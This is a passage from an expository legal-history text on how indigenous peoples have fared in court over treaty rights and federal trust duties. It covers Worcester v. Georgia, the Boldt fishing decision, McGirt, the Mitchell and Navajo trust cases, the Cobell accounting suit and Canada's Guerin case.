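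California shows how much depended on whether the Senate ratified a treaty. In 1851 and 1852 federal agents signed 18 treaties with tribes there, which would have reserved more than seven million acres. The Senate rejected all of them in secret and kept the documents sealed until 1905. A few years after rejecting them, it ratified the treaties Stevens made with the weak and outnumbered tribes of Puget Sound, who could eventually claim up to half the harvestable salmon. The California tribes had no treaty a court could enforce, and in 1944 they won about $5 million after deductions. Ratification wasn't the only difference between the two cases, because the gold rush brought far more settlers to California and many of them killed Indians in large numbers. Still, the Puget Sound tribes could not have won their salmon claim under a treaty the Senate had rejected.

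A ratified treaty was not enough without someone able to sue on it. The United States brought *Winans* and *Winters* on the tribes' behalf, and the Māori Council, which Parliament had set up in 1962, brought the Lands case. A people that had lost its government, records and shared identity would have struggled to use even a well-written treaty. Claims could also succeed without a treaty, as when the Meriam won recognition of their title in Australia.

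How much the stronger side stood to lose probably mattered too. In *Winans* and *Winters*, a few landowners and irrigators lost, not the federal government. The Lands case delayed a sale of public assets but did not cancel any private owner's title. None of these rulings threatened the stronger side's hold on the country, and treaty claims that did would have been much harder to win.

These victories still depended on force, and the stronger side supplied it. Yakama fishers could cross private land because a federal court was prepared to send officers against an owner who stopped them. A court can also recognise a treaty right but decline to enforce it. In June 2017 a federal judge ruled that the US Army Corps of Engineers had not properly studied how the Dakota Access Pipeline might affect the Standing Rock Sioux's treaty rights. Deloria and colleagues note that the pipeline was already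 running and the judge refused to shut it down.

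## Courts and the enforcement of rulings

The Standing Rock Sioux won a ruling about the Dakota Access Pipeline, but the oil kept flowing. A people that goes to court to protect its land or resources needs five things:

1. Standing, which means that the court accepts the people, or somebody acting for it, as a party entitled to bring the claim.
2. A judge who does not answer to whoever is taking the land.
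3. A treaty, statute or precedent that the judge can apply in the people's favour.
4. A remedy that protects the right in practice, such as the return of land or an order to stop using it.
5. An executive, with its police and soldiers, that obeys the order.

If a claim had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, it would meet all of them only about a third of the time. In practice the conditions are not independent, because a government that badly wants a people's land can often undermine several at once.

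### Two attempts by the Cherokee

By the late 1820s the Cherokee in Georgia were farmers with a printing press and a written constitution. The United States had guaranteed their remaining land by treaty in 1791. Georgia wanted that land, especially after gold was found there in 1829. The state passed laws that abolished the Cherokee government, confiscated much of the land and forbade the Cherokee to dig for gold on it. President Andrew Jackson withdrew the federal troops from the goldfields. The Cherokee then hired William Wirt, a former US attorney general.

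In The New Republic's *For Their Own Good*, Justice Stephen Breyer explains why Wirt could not rely on Georgia's judges. A Georgia court had convicted Corn Tassel, a Cherokee, of murdering another Cherokee inside Cherokee territory. When Wirt appealed to the US Supreme Court, the governor promised to use force against any interference. The legislature told officials to go ahead with the execution, and they hanged Corn Tassel two days later. A Cherokee landowner had little reason to expect better treatment from the same courts.

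In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee's lawyer, William Wirt, sued Georgia directly in the Supreme Court, which can hear disputes between a state and a foreign state. Chief Justice Marshall accepted that the Cherokee were a distinct political society but held that they were not a foreign state. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. The Cherokee therefore had no standing, and the Court dismissed the case without ruling on their treaty. Two justices dissented. Marshall also doubted that a court could properly restrain Georgia's use of force, so standing may not have been his only concern.

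The Cherokee Nation soon had a stronger case to support. Georgia required white people in Cherokee country to hold a state licence and swear to support its laws, and in 1831 it arrested eleven missionaries who had not done so. Nine accepted pardons after their conviction, but Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler refused and went to prison under sentences of four years' hard labour. As US citizens appealing against their own convictions, they clearly had standing, and the Cherokee Nation hired their lawyers. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall held, with one justice dissenting, that "the laws of Georgia can have no force" in Cherokee territory.

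### What the judgment ordered

Marshall's reasoning applied to the whole Cherokee Nation, but he ordered relief for only two prisoners. DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution* reproduces the order in Butler's case. It cancelled his conviction, dismissed the charge and directed the Georgia court that had tried him to carry this out. It did not require Georgia to leave Cherokee land or the president or the army to do anything. The Cherokee Nation was not a party, so it had no order of its own to enforce.

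The Georgia court refused to free the men and would not put its refusal in writing, so the Supreme Court had no written decision to review. Under the law of the time, the justices could generally enforce such a judgment themselves only after sending it back to the state court once, and they had adjourned until January 1833. In 1832 Jackson therefore had no federal order that he was clearly bound to enforce, and he did not want one. The famous remark attributed to him, that Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it, is probably a later invention. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* quotes what he wrote to a friend: "The decision of the supreme court has fell still born".

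Jackson's conduct later that year suggests that he was more unwilling than unable to act against Georgia. In November 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. Jackson replied that no state could annul federal law, and he backed a bill to enforce it. His tolerance of Georgia now looked inconsistent, and he wanted Georgia's support against South Carolina. According to *Cherokee Indian Cases*, he convinced the governor, Wilson Lumpkin, that freeing Worcester would distance Georgia from South Carolina's position. The missionaries dropped their case, and Lumpkin released them in January 1833, ten months after the ruling. The deal ended the confrontation between Georgia and the court without returning any land to the Cherokee.

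In *Worcester v. Georgia* (2010), Sundquist places the blame on all three branches of the federal government. But even full obedience to the judgment might not have saved the Cherokee homeland, because Marshall had ruled against Georgia, and the federal government could still acquire the land by treaty. In December 1835 a few hundred Cherokee, out of more than 17,000, met at New Echota and agreed to give it up. Nearly all the others protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, just over the two-thirds it needed. Enforcing *Worcester* would probably have helped the Cherokee mainly by letting them refuse a treaty for longer, since many of those who signed had concluded that life under Georgia's laws was hopeless.

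The army began rounding up about 19,000 Cherokee in May 1838. Humanities' *Trails of Tears, Plural* (2024) estimates that some 2,000 died of measles, dysentery and fevers in detention camps that summer, and another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the way west or soon after arriving. Butler, whose conviction the Supreme Court had overturned, travelled with them as a doctor. He put the deaths at more than 4,000, nearly a fifth of the Cherokee population, according to the National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears*. Some population projections give losses above 10,000, but these include children who were never born because of the removal.

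### The Boldt decision

The tribes of Puget Sound also had federal treaties and a hostile state government, but they won in court and eventually got what the court awarded them. In the 1850s Governor Isaac Stevens promised them the right to fish at their usual places "in common with all citizens of the Territory". The clause appears in six treaties, and a federal judge, Orrick, later described a long chain of court opinions about its 27 words.

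After the Supreme Court ruled in *Winans* that landowners could not shut treaty fishers out, Washington State used its own fishing laws to restrict them. By the mid-1960s the tribes were taking about 6% of the Puget Sound harvest, according to *The Third Sovereign* (Sullivan, 2025). Wardens arrested Billy Frank Jr., a Nisqually fisherman, more than four dozen times. From 1964 activists held "fish-ins", fishing in defiance of the state and drawing reporters to the arrests. In 1970 police raided a camp on the Puyallup River with rifles, batons and tear gas. They gassed bystanders including Stan Pitkin, the US attorney for western Washington, who sued the state on the tribes' behalf within days.

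The case went to George Boldt, a conservative federal judge who had just jailed anti-war protesters. The state argued that the tribes' culture was already declining rapidly in 1854 and that the fishing right no longer mattered. The anthropologist Barbara Lane testified that the tribes had instead adapted and traded with the newcomers. Twenty-nine tribal members described how they still fished, and one explained how the Quinault had long managed their fishery and disciplined people who overfished.

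The tribes' share depended on what "in common with" meant. If it gave each tribal fisher only the same chance as anyone else, the tribes could expect about 11% of the commercial harvest, since about 800 Indians fished commercially in the state, against some 6,600 other people. Boldt ruled on 12 February 1974 that the phrase meant "sharing equally", which gave the tribes and everyone else each the opportunity to take up to half the harvestable fish. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *Words 'in common with' pivotal to Judge Boldt ruling* explains that he relied partly on a dictionary. He also relied on historical evidence about what the signers had understood.

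Harvestable fish are those left after enough have escaped to spawn. If a million salmon return and 400,000 must reach the spawning grounds, 600,000 are harvestable and the tribes may take up to 300,000. Boldt did not guarantee them that catch. Environmental Law Reporter's *Federal-State Friction Building Over Indian Fishing Rights in Washington* (2011) explains that he ordered the state to write rules giving each side the chance to catch its half. He also recognised the tribes' authority to regulate their own members' fishing.

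### The state resists and the court takes over

An appeals court upheld Boldt in 1975, but many people in Washington refused to accept the ruling. Non-Native fishers rammed tribal boats and cut nets. When the state's Department of Fisheries wrote the rules that Boldt required, other fishers challenged them in state court. Environmental Law Reporter's *Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Ass'n v. Tollefson* (1977) describes how Washington's highest court struck the rules down, holding that state law let the department protect fish stocks but not correct social imbalances. A federal court had therefore ordered officials to do what state judges forbade.

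Boldt responded by running much of the fishery himself. *United States v. State of Washington* (1978) lists orders he made, including an injunction that halted proceedings in a state court in October 1977 and limits on non-treaty salmon fishing from 1978 onwards. Some of his orders also bound fishers who had not been parties to the case, since an order against the state alone would not have stopped them from fishing. The appeals court approved these powers.

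In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (July 1979), the US Supreme Court largely upheld Boldt's ruling. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, held that the tribes had a right to a share of each run of fish, not just an equal chance to fish. The Court capped that share at half and said that a judge could reduce it if the tribes needed less for "a moderate living". It also changed the accounting so that fish caught on reservations counted towards the tribal half. The Court rejected the argument that state law excused officials from obeying, and confirmed that Boldt could supervise the fishery directly if they refused. It compared Washington's resistance to the fight against school desegregation.

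After that the state mostly gave in, and tribal and state officials began to manage the salmon together. By the mid-1980s the tribes were catching roughly half. But the runs have shrunk, and half of a poor run may be less than the tribes need. In 2001 the tribes went back to court over state road culverts that block salmon from their spawning streams, and in 2018 an evenly divided Supreme Court left in place an order to replace hundreds of the culverts.

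### What had changed since 1832

The United States brought the Boldt case as the tribes' trustee. This removed the question of standing and put federal prosecutors on the tribes' side, which Jackson had abandoned. President Nixon had told Congress two months before the suit that he supported tribal self-determination. Federal support does not fully explain why the ruling was enforced, because the United States had also won *Winans*, and decades of arrests followed. *Winans* bound particular landowners, whereas Boldt kept control of his case for years and issued a new order whenever the state found a new way to resist.

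Federal courts had also become harder to defy. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a school desegregation order against the governor. Officials in Washington State knew a president might do the same to them, whereas Georgia's officials had good reason to think Jackson would not. The threat was enough in Washington, and no soldiers were needed.

The stakes were also lower in Washington State than in Georgia. Georgia's leaders wanted millions of acres and a goldfield, and one of its congressmen warned that the federal government would have to turn the state into "a howling wilderness" before it could enforce the judgment. The Boldt decision badly hurt some commercial fishers, but it did not cost most Washington State voters their homes or jobs. If Boldt had awarded the tribes half the land in Seattle, the state would surely have resisted much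 harder, and probably no president would have sent troops. The case is therefore good evidence that courts can protect a valuable resource from a hostile state government, but weaker evidence that they could have protected the Cherokee homeland.

### A Ute claim without usable law

A people can have standing to sue and a reasonably independent judge and still lose because the stronger side never enacted the law their claim depends on. In 1880 the Uncompahgre, a band of the Ute, agreed to give up their reservation in Colorado in return for individual farms. Officials decided that Colorado did not have enough suitable land for them, and in 1882 President Arthur set aside 1.9 million acres in Utah as a reservation. The government later divided about 12,500 acres among individuals, sold about 400,000, and still holds the remaining 1.5 million.

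In 2016 the Ute Indian Tribe asked the Interior Department to restore land in Utah to the tribe under the 1934 law that ended allotment. That law lets the department return "remaining surplus lands" to tribes, but courts have read this to mean only land whose sale proceeds would belong to the tribe. The Act of 1880 gave the Ute a claim to money from the land they had "released and conveyed" to the United States, and the dispute was over whether this included the land in Utah.

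The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the tribe in *Ute Indian Tribe v. United States* on 31 July 2026. Judge Katsas reasoned that the Ute could only have conveyed land they owned in 1880, all of it in Colorado. The tribe argued that the Utah reservation replaced the old one and carried the same rights. Katsas replied that the 1880 agreement had promised individual farms, not a new reservation, and had required the Ute to pay $1.25 an acre for farms outside Colorado. The president's 1882 order did not give the tribe a right to payment either, because he had no power to grant one. In September the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Ute Tribe's 1.5M-Acre Land Fight*.

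On the wording of the 1880 Act, Katsas has the better argument. But the tribe's complaint was about that wording. In a filing, the Ute Indian Tribe (2025) called the government's position a plan for the "theft" of land promised as a "permanent home". The law was unfair, so applying it carefully produced an unfair result. Congress wrote it after another Ute band killed several federal officials, and the Ute had little say in it. Even if the tribe had won, the land would only have become eligible for return. The secretary of the interior would still have had to find that returning it was in the public interest.

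### McGirt and its narrowing

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, the US Supreme Court confirmed that the Muscogee reservation still existed. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, of sexual offences committed inside the old Muscogee boundaries. If that land was still a reservation, the case belonged in federal court. Oklahoma argued that the reservation had disappeared in practice after allotment and a century of state control. The Court ruled five to four that long disregard of the promise of a reservation was no reason to cancel it, and that only Congress could dissolve the reservation, by clear words, which it had never done.

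After Oklahoma's courts extended *McGirt* to other tribes, recognised reservations covered about 43% of the state. Private landowners kept their property, because the ruling concerned jurisdiction, not ownership. This made it much easier to accept than a return of land would have been. Oklahoma still asked the Supreme Court to overrule the decision. The justices declined, but agreed to decide whether the state could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations.

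In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state can prosecute non-Natives for crimes against Natives on reservations. Most lawyers had assumed that only the federal government had this power unless Congress gave it to a state. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a reservation is part of the state around it, so the state has authority there unless federal law removes that authority. Justice Gorsuch, who had written the majority opinion in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), opened his dissent with Georgia's arrest of Samuel Worcester. Supporters of the ruling could say that it gave Native victims a second prosecutor, but for the tribes it weakened the principle that states have no say in their territory without their consent or that of Congress.

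*McGirt* and *Castro-Huerta* raised different questions, but the change in justices between them matters. Justice Ginsburg, who voted with the majority in *McGirt*, died two months after the ruling. Her successor, Justice Barrett, joined the four *McGirt* dissenters to form the majority in *Castro-Huerta*. Federal judges are independent of Oklahoma, but the president and Senate choose them, and tribes have little influence over either.

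### Years between ruling and result

In two well-known cases outside the United States, a people won a right in court and then waited a long time for it to be enforced. The Awas Tingni, a Mayangna community in the forests of eastern Nicaragua, had no written title to their land, so the government treated it as its own and in 1996 licensed a Korean-owned company to log about 62,000 hectares for thirty years. The community got little help from Nicaragua's courts and took its claim to the inter-American human rights system. On 31 August 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the right to property covers land a community holds by custom. It ordered Nicaragua to mark the boundaries and issue a title within 15 months.

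Nicaragua issued the title to about 73,000 hectares in December 2008, six years after the deadline. Part of the delay was reasonable, since the country had no procedure for titling such land until 2003 and neighbouring communities had overlapping claims. But the court had no police and could only demand reports and criticise the government. Settlers kept moving in before and after 2008, so the community's right to the land is still much weaker in practice than in law.

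Norway has strong courts and a government that normally obeys them. In October 2021 its Supreme Court ruled unanimously that two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the right of Sámi reindeer herders to practise their culture, because the turbines had ruined winter pastures. A lower court had awarded the herders about 90 million kroner to feed their animals in place of the lost grazing. The Supreme Court declared the licences invalid but did not say what should happen to the 151 turbines, which the government had let the companies build while the litigation continued.

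The turbines kept running. The government said it needed to study how to repair the violation, and after 500 days young Sámi activists occupied ministry buildings in Oslo. The prime minister then apologised. Settlements in December 2023 and March 2024 gave the two herding groups yearly payments and additional winter pasture but left the turbines standing. Like the homesteads on disputed tribal land in the American West, the finished wind farms made a full remedy much more expensive, since demolishing them in 2021 would have cost far more than stopping construction in 2018.

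| Ruling | What the court decided | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Worcester* (1832) | Georgia must free two missionaries; its laws have no force on Cherokee land | The governor released the men; the Cherokee lost the land | 10 months for the men |
| Boldt (1974) | Tribes may take up to half the harvestable fish | The tribal catch reached about half in the mid-1980s | About 10 years |
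| *Awas Tingni* (2001) | Nicaragua must title the land within 15 months | Nicaragua issued the title, but settlers remained | 7 years 3 months |
| *Fosen* (2021) | The wind farm licences are invalid | The herders settled, and the turbines stayed | 2 years 2 months and 2 years 5 months |

Delay harms a people even when it finally wins. If a community values each year's use of its land 5% less than the previous year's, a seven-year wait reduces the land's value to it by about 30%, not counting the trees that loggers remove during the wait. The party in possession gains from the delay, so it has a reason to appeal and to comply slowly unless the court penalizes delay.

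### Whether courts legitimise loss

Some critics of federal Indian law think that courts have mainly helped the stronger side. A favourable judgment lets a government that seizes land say that the law has settled the matter, instead of having to defend the seizure itself. Turtle Talk's *Justice Breyer on the Cherokee Cases* (2010) objects to using *Worcester* as a lesson in respect for courts, because judges have since used Indian law mostly as a "cudgel" against tribal rights. Breyer himself said that the Supreme Court obviously won the Cherokee cases and the Cherokee obviously lost.

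Counts of wins and losses give the critics some support. Truthout's *Indigenous Sovereignty Is Under Attack as Supreme Court Bends Rules for Settlers* reports that tribal interests lost two-thirds of their Supreme Court cases over thirty years. The Tribal Supreme Court Project's *25th Anniversary Report* (2026), by a group that coordinates the tribes' legal work, found that tribes were losing about 80% of their cases by 2001 but won 14 of 20 in the ten terms to mid-2025. The improvement is too large to be luck. The evidence that tribes now have better than even odds is weaker, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 14 times in 20 about 6% of the time. The project credits better coordination, but notes that Gorsuch joined the court during this period and voted with the majority in nearly all the tribes' wins.

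These counts give a dispute over legal costs the same weight as one over half of Oklahoma. They also leave out cases that never reached the Supreme Court, and in its early years the project worked hard to keep cases from getting there. If a tribe settles because it fears the Court, the settlement is not counted as a loss.

The critics' argument is strongest where a judgment closed off a claim that a tribe might otherwise have won through politics. Alaska Natives obtained a large settlement from Congress sixteen years after *Tee-Hit-Ton* (1955), which had looked like such a case. In many other cases the stronger side did not need a judge's approval; Georgia, for example, lost in court and kept the land. Lumpkin later called the Cherokees' lawyers an "unmitigated curse" on their clients, but by then he was one of the commissioners in charge of removal, and the Cherokees who hired those lawyers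 had few other ways to resist.

Winning in court also gave some peoples what they had failed to get by other means. After decades of protest and arrests, the Puget Sound tribes still had about 6% of the catch when Boldt ruled. *Worcester* became useful again in the second half of the twentieth century, when the Supreme Court relied on it to limit state power over reservations, by which time the Cherokee had been gone from Georgia for more than a hundred years.

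## Trust duties and guardianship

The United States was acting as the tribes' trustee when it sued Washington State over salmon. It also manages the land it holds in trust for tribes and their members, approving leases, selling timber and collecting much of the income. If it mismanages the land or the income, the tribes and their members have to sue their own trustee.

A *trust duty* is a legal duty to manage property or affairs for someone else's benefit. The *trustee* controls the property, and the *beneficiary* is the one entitled to benefit from it. Suppose a trustee holds a forest for a family, and the timber is worth $100,000. If he sells the timber to his brother for $60,000, he breaks the duty of loyalty, which forbids him to favour himself or anyone else over the family. If he sells it to a stranger for $60,000 because he never asked for other bids, he breaks the duty of care, which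 requires him to manage the forest as a prudent person would manage his own. If he gets the full price but cannot show where the money went, he breaks the duty to account.

A trust also needs a court that can order the trustee to make good the loss. Without one, the trustee has made only a political promise, and voters may punish him for breaking it but no judge will enforce it. Charity gives even less security, because the giver can stop at any time. A guardian also has duties to another person, but he makes the ward's decisions, such as where to live and what to sign. Guardianship therefore takes power away from the person it protects, while a trust need only take away control of the property.

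### Wards of the nation

In 1831 Chief Justice Marshall compared the tribes to wards to explain why the Cherokee could not sue as a foreign state, but he did not spell out what the guardian owed them. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court used the comparison to give Congress more power. It upheld a law that let federal courts try one Indian for killing another on a reservation, although nothing in the Constitution clearly authorised such a law. The justices found the authority in the tribes' weakness, from which, they wrote, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". They partly blamed the federal government for that weakness, so on their reasoning the government had gained authority over the tribes by weakening them.

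The tribes could rarely enforce the duty that came with this power. From 1863 the law kept their claims out of the federal Court of Claims, so each tribe needed a special act of Congress before it could sue. The law professor Matthew Fletcher argued before the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs that the idea of guardian and ward gave Congress and federal officials licence to interfere in tribes' internal affairs and even to take their property without fair payment. The Burke Act had given officials this kind of licence by letting them decide which landowners were "competent".

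In *Seminole Nation v. United States* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the government much more like an ordinary trustee. An 1856 treaty required the government to pay individual Seminole a total of $25,000 a year in interest on a trust fund. Between 1870 and 1874 it instead paid $66,422.64 to the tribe's treasurer and creditors, at the request of the tribe's General Council. The Seminole Nation later alleged that the council had been corrupt and that federal officials knew this. The council's request might have excused an ordinary debtor, but the court held the government to the stricter standard of a trustee. If officials knew that the council was defrauding its people, the government still owed the money, apart from whatever the council had spent for the nation's benefit.

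The justices said the government's conduct should meet "the most exacting fiduciary standards". A *fiduciary* is anyone who owes another person loyalty of this kind. They quoted an earlier judge, Benjamin Cardozo, who held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place".

The Supreme Court was less strict about the accounts in the same case. The lower court had found that the government owed the Seminole $18,388.30. It then deducted $705,337.33 that the government had spent on them without being obliged to, so they received nothing. Congress had ordered such deductions in 1935. A private trustee could not normally buy a beneficiary gifts and subtract their cost from what he owed. The Supreme Court accepted the deductions in principle but told the lower court to identify exactly which gifts it was deducting.

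### Two lawsuits over the same trees

In 1946 Congress gave tribes general permission to sue the United States over new claims. To win money, a claimant must also point to a law that a court can fairly read as requiring compensation. Two lawsuits about a rainforest on the coast of Washington State show how much the outcome depends on which law the claimant cites.

Allotment had divided the Quinault reservation into 2,340 plots, most of them 80 acres of heavy timber. In 1971 the tribe, an owners' association and 1,465 individual owners sued the government for mismanaging the forest. They alleged it had sold timber below market value, failed to collect payment for some of it, and charged excessive fees. The government told the court damages might reach $100 million.

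The owners first relied on the Dawes Act, under which the United States held each plot "in trust" for its owner. In *Mitchell I* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to three. Early drafts of the Act would have given the owners title at once but barred them from selling. Senator Dawes replaced this with a trust because he feared that states would tax land the owners held outright. The majority concluded that "in trust" meant only that nobody could sell or tax the land. Congress had expected the owners to farm it, so the Act gave the government no duty to manage the forest.

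The owners then relied on other laws, and in *United States v. Mitchell* (1983), known as *Mitchell II*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. In 1910 Congress had put the Interior Department in charge of timber sales, and it later required the department to keep the forests productive and consider the owners' best interests. The department's rules covered almost every aspect of forest management, including the height of the stumps. The court held that such extensive control, under laws meant to benefit the owners, created a full trust duty, and that a trustee who breaches such a duty must pay damages.

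The government had argued that an order to manage the forest better in future would be enough. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the owners could not monitor the forest themselves. Many were poorly educated, most lived elsewhere, and many did not know exactly where their plots were. By the time they discovered bad management, the trees might be gone. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected that a trust requires an intention to create one, and that Congress had never consented to pay damages. His objection has some force, because Congress controls public spending. But few members of Congress depended on Quinault votes, so relying on Congress for a remedy would have left the owners with little protection.

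### Coal and a crumbling fort

In 1964 the Navajo Nation leased land to a company that became part of Peabody Coal, for a royalty of 37.5 cents a ton. The interior secretary could adjust the rate after twenty years. According to Washington University's case summary, *United States v. Navajo Nation*, the Interior Department raised the royalty to 20% of the coal's value and Peabody appealed. A lobbyist for Peabody then met Secretary Donald Hodel privately. Hodel told the official handling the appeal not to decide it and to encourage the two sides to negotiate. The tribe, which did not know about the meeting and was under financial pressure, settled for 12.5%.

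The tribe sued for $600 million, and in 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected its claim by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the mineral leasing law left negotiation to the tribe and gave the secretary only the power to approve the result, provided that the royalty met a low minimum. A FindLaw commentary objected that earlier cases had treated the secretary as the tribe's advocate, whereas Hodel had in effect been the company's. That criticism is hard to answer on the facts, but the majority held that even disloyal conduct did not entitle the tribe to damages unless it broke a specific duty in a statute or regulation.

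The Navajo Nation tried again with different statutes and lost unanimously at the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Navajo Nation* (2009). The Court added that even "comprehensive control" over Indian coal does not by itself create a duty that courts can enforce. Navajo Times' *Case closed* reports that Justice Scalia said the tribe could not "mix and match" parts of several laws.

The White Mountain Apache Tribe won its case on the same day in 2003 that the Navajo first lost theirs. In 1960 Congress had declared that the old military post of Fort Apache, in Arizona, was "held by the United States in trust for the White Mountain Apache Tribe". It also let the interior secretary use the buildings for offices or a school. The Interior Department used about thirty of them and let some fall into ruin. Engineers hired by the tribe estimated that repairs would cost about $14 million.

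The 1960 law did not mention maintenance, but the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four in *United States v. White Mountain Apache Tribe* (2003) that a trustee who occupies the property must not let it fall apart. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the law gave the government no more duties than the Dawes Act had. The government later settled for about $12 million.

| Case | What the law provided | Who was in charge | Tribal side |
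|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitchell I* (1980) | Land held "in trust", to prevent sale and state tax | The owners, in theory | Lost |
| *Mitchell II* (1983) | Detailed duties for managing timber | Federal foresters | Won |
| *Navajo Nation* (2003 and 2009) | A power to approve coal leases, with a minimum royalty | The tribe, in theory, with federal approval | Lost |
| *White Mountain Apache* (2003) | Land held "in trust", with a right for the government to use it | The government, which occupied the buildings | Won |

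The successful claims involved both federal control and a law that either listed the government's duties or expressly created a trust over the property the government was using. The word "trust" alone was not enough in *Mitchell I*, nor was control alone in 2009. The distinction is narrow, and only Justices Ginsburg and Breyer were in the majority in both 2003 cases. Four other justices would have rejected both claims, and the remaining three would have allowed both.

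These rules give the government a reason to write vague laws. The government may have to pay for breaking a trustee's duties if Congress has listed them in detail, but probably won't if Congress has given the same officials wide powers and few duties.

### Legal advice and water

A private trustee who asks a lawyer how to manage a trust usually has to show the advice to the beneficiary, since it concerns the beneficiary's property. The Jicarilla Apache of New Mexico relied on this rule when they sued over the government's investment of their trust funds and asked to see 155 documents. In *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court let the government keep its legal advice secret. Justice Alito wrote that the government acts as a sovereign pursuing its own policy, pays its own lawyers, and owes only the trust duties it has accepted by statute. Justice Sotomayor, the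 only dissenter, thought the government was doing a trustee's ordinary work and that its poor record in that role made disclosure more important. Her argument seems stronger when the advice is about investments, which have little to do with national policy. The ruling made it harder for tribes to find evidence of the breaches they had to prove.

In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo Nation sought a court order making the federal government assess the tribe's water needs and plan how to meet them. It did not ask for money. The tribe had a right to water under the rule in *Winters*, but no one had settled how much. The Supreme Court refused the request by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the treaty of 1868 imposed no duty to take "affirmative steps to secure water", and he worried that such a duty might extend to building pipelines and wells.

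Justice Gorsuch replied for the dissenters that the tribe had asked for much less. He argued that because the United States held the tribe's water rights in trust, it should at least find out what they were. The government had also opposed the tribe's attempts to speak for itself in earlier litigation over the Colorado River. Gorsuch compared the Navajo to people at a motor vehicle office who wait in one line after another and learn each time that it is the wrong one. He also relied on how the Navajo who signed the treaty would have understood its promise of a permanent home.

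Kavanaugh was right that paying for pipelines is a decision for Congress. But a trustee's duty to count what it holds for somebody else is far narrower, and it is hard to see what remains of a trust without it. The ruling left the tribe to negotiate with Arizona or fight in the state's courts. *Supreme Court Keeps Navajo Nation Waiting for Water* (Smith, Farooq and Olalde, 2023) reports that a settlement collapsed in 2010 because Congress thought it too expensive. In 2020 Arizona legislators proposed renewing tribes' casino licences only after the tribes had settled their water claims.

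### The missing accounts

Elouise Cobell, a banker and the treasurer of the Blackfeet in Montana, spent years asking the government what had happened to the income from individual trust land. Oil companies, loggers and ranchers paid to use allotted plots, and the Interior Department was supposed to pass the money on to the owners. Congress ordered a proper accounting in 1994. In June 1996, Cobell and four others sued on behalf of everyone with an individual trust account. The plaintiffs estimated that there were around 500,000 account holders, while the government estimated about 250,000.

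In 1999 the department admitted that it could not tell all account holders where their money had come from. It did not adequately control payments into and out of the accounts, and it lacked written policies for much of its accounting. In December of that year, Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that the government had breached its duties, and an appeals court agreed in 2001. Later in 2001, Lamberth ordered the department to disconnect many of its computers from the internet because outsiders could get into the trust records. Some offices stayed offline until 2008.

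Lamberth held two interior secretaries in contempt of court, although an appeals court overturned one of the findings. In 2006 the appeals court removed him from the case because his language about the department had become too hostile. His successor, James Robertson, concluded in 2008 that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend. He awarded the plaintiffs $455.6 million, but the appeals court cancelled the award in July 2009. The two sides settled that December, after thirteen years of litigation.

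Estimates of what the government owed ran from a few million dollars to $176 billion. Much of this range comes from disagreement over who should bear the risk of missing records. Suppose an account received $1,000 long ago and surviving papers show payments of $700. If the owner has to prove that the other $300 never arrived, the government owes nothing. If the trustee has to prove that it did, the government owes $300 plus interest, a total of about $5,600 at 5% a year compounded over sixty years. Under ordinary trust law, courts tend to resolve such doubts against the trustee, who was responsible for keeping the records.

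The settlement was worth $3.4 billion, about 2% of the plaintiffs' highest estimate of $176 billion and about 7% of the roughly $47 billion they were seeking by the trial in 2008. These percentages overstate the compensation, because $2 billion was for buying small shares of divided plots, which then went to tribes, and the people who received that money gave up land in exchange. The remaining $1.4 billion was about three times what Robertson had awarded, but less than 1% of the plaintiffs' highest estimate.

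Nobody can tell whether $1.4 billion was fair, because the accounts that would show how much was owed do not exist. Cobell died in 2011, before any payments were made.

### Canada's golf course

The Musqueam people own a reserve in Vancouver. In 1957 they agreed to let the Canadian government lease 162 acres of it to a golf club, on terms that officials described to them at a meeting. Canadian law did not let them lease the land to the club themselves. The government then signed a 75-year lease on much worse terms, with a fixed rent for the first fifteen years and a low limit on the next increase. The Musqueam did not get a copy until 1970.

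In *Guerin v. The Queen* (1984), the Canadian government argued that any trust was merely political, so no court could enforce it. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this and restored an award of $10 million. The judges gave different reasons, and Justice Brian Dickson's became the most influential. He held that the relationship was not strictly a trust, but that the government owed a similar duty of loyalty. A people who wanted to sell or lease reserve land had to surrender it to the Crown first, and Dickson reasoned that the duty arose from the wide discretion this gave the Crown over their interests.

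Dickson looked at the power officials held, whereas an American court would have looked for a statute telling them how to negotiate the lease. His approach protects beneficiaries better where the government writes the statutes, because the government cannot escape the duty just by leaving it out of them. The disadvantage is that officials may not learn what they owed until a judge tells them. Later Canadian rulings limited the duty, partly because the Crown has to balance many groups' interests.

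### One trustee, several clients

Trust law usually forbids trustees from having conflicts of interest, but federal Indian law makes them part of the government's role as trustee. The government used the buildings at Fort Apache for its own purposes, and it bought land from tribes whose other land it managed. The Interior Department also contains the agency that built many of the West's dams and supplies irrigators with water, often from rivers that tribes rely on.

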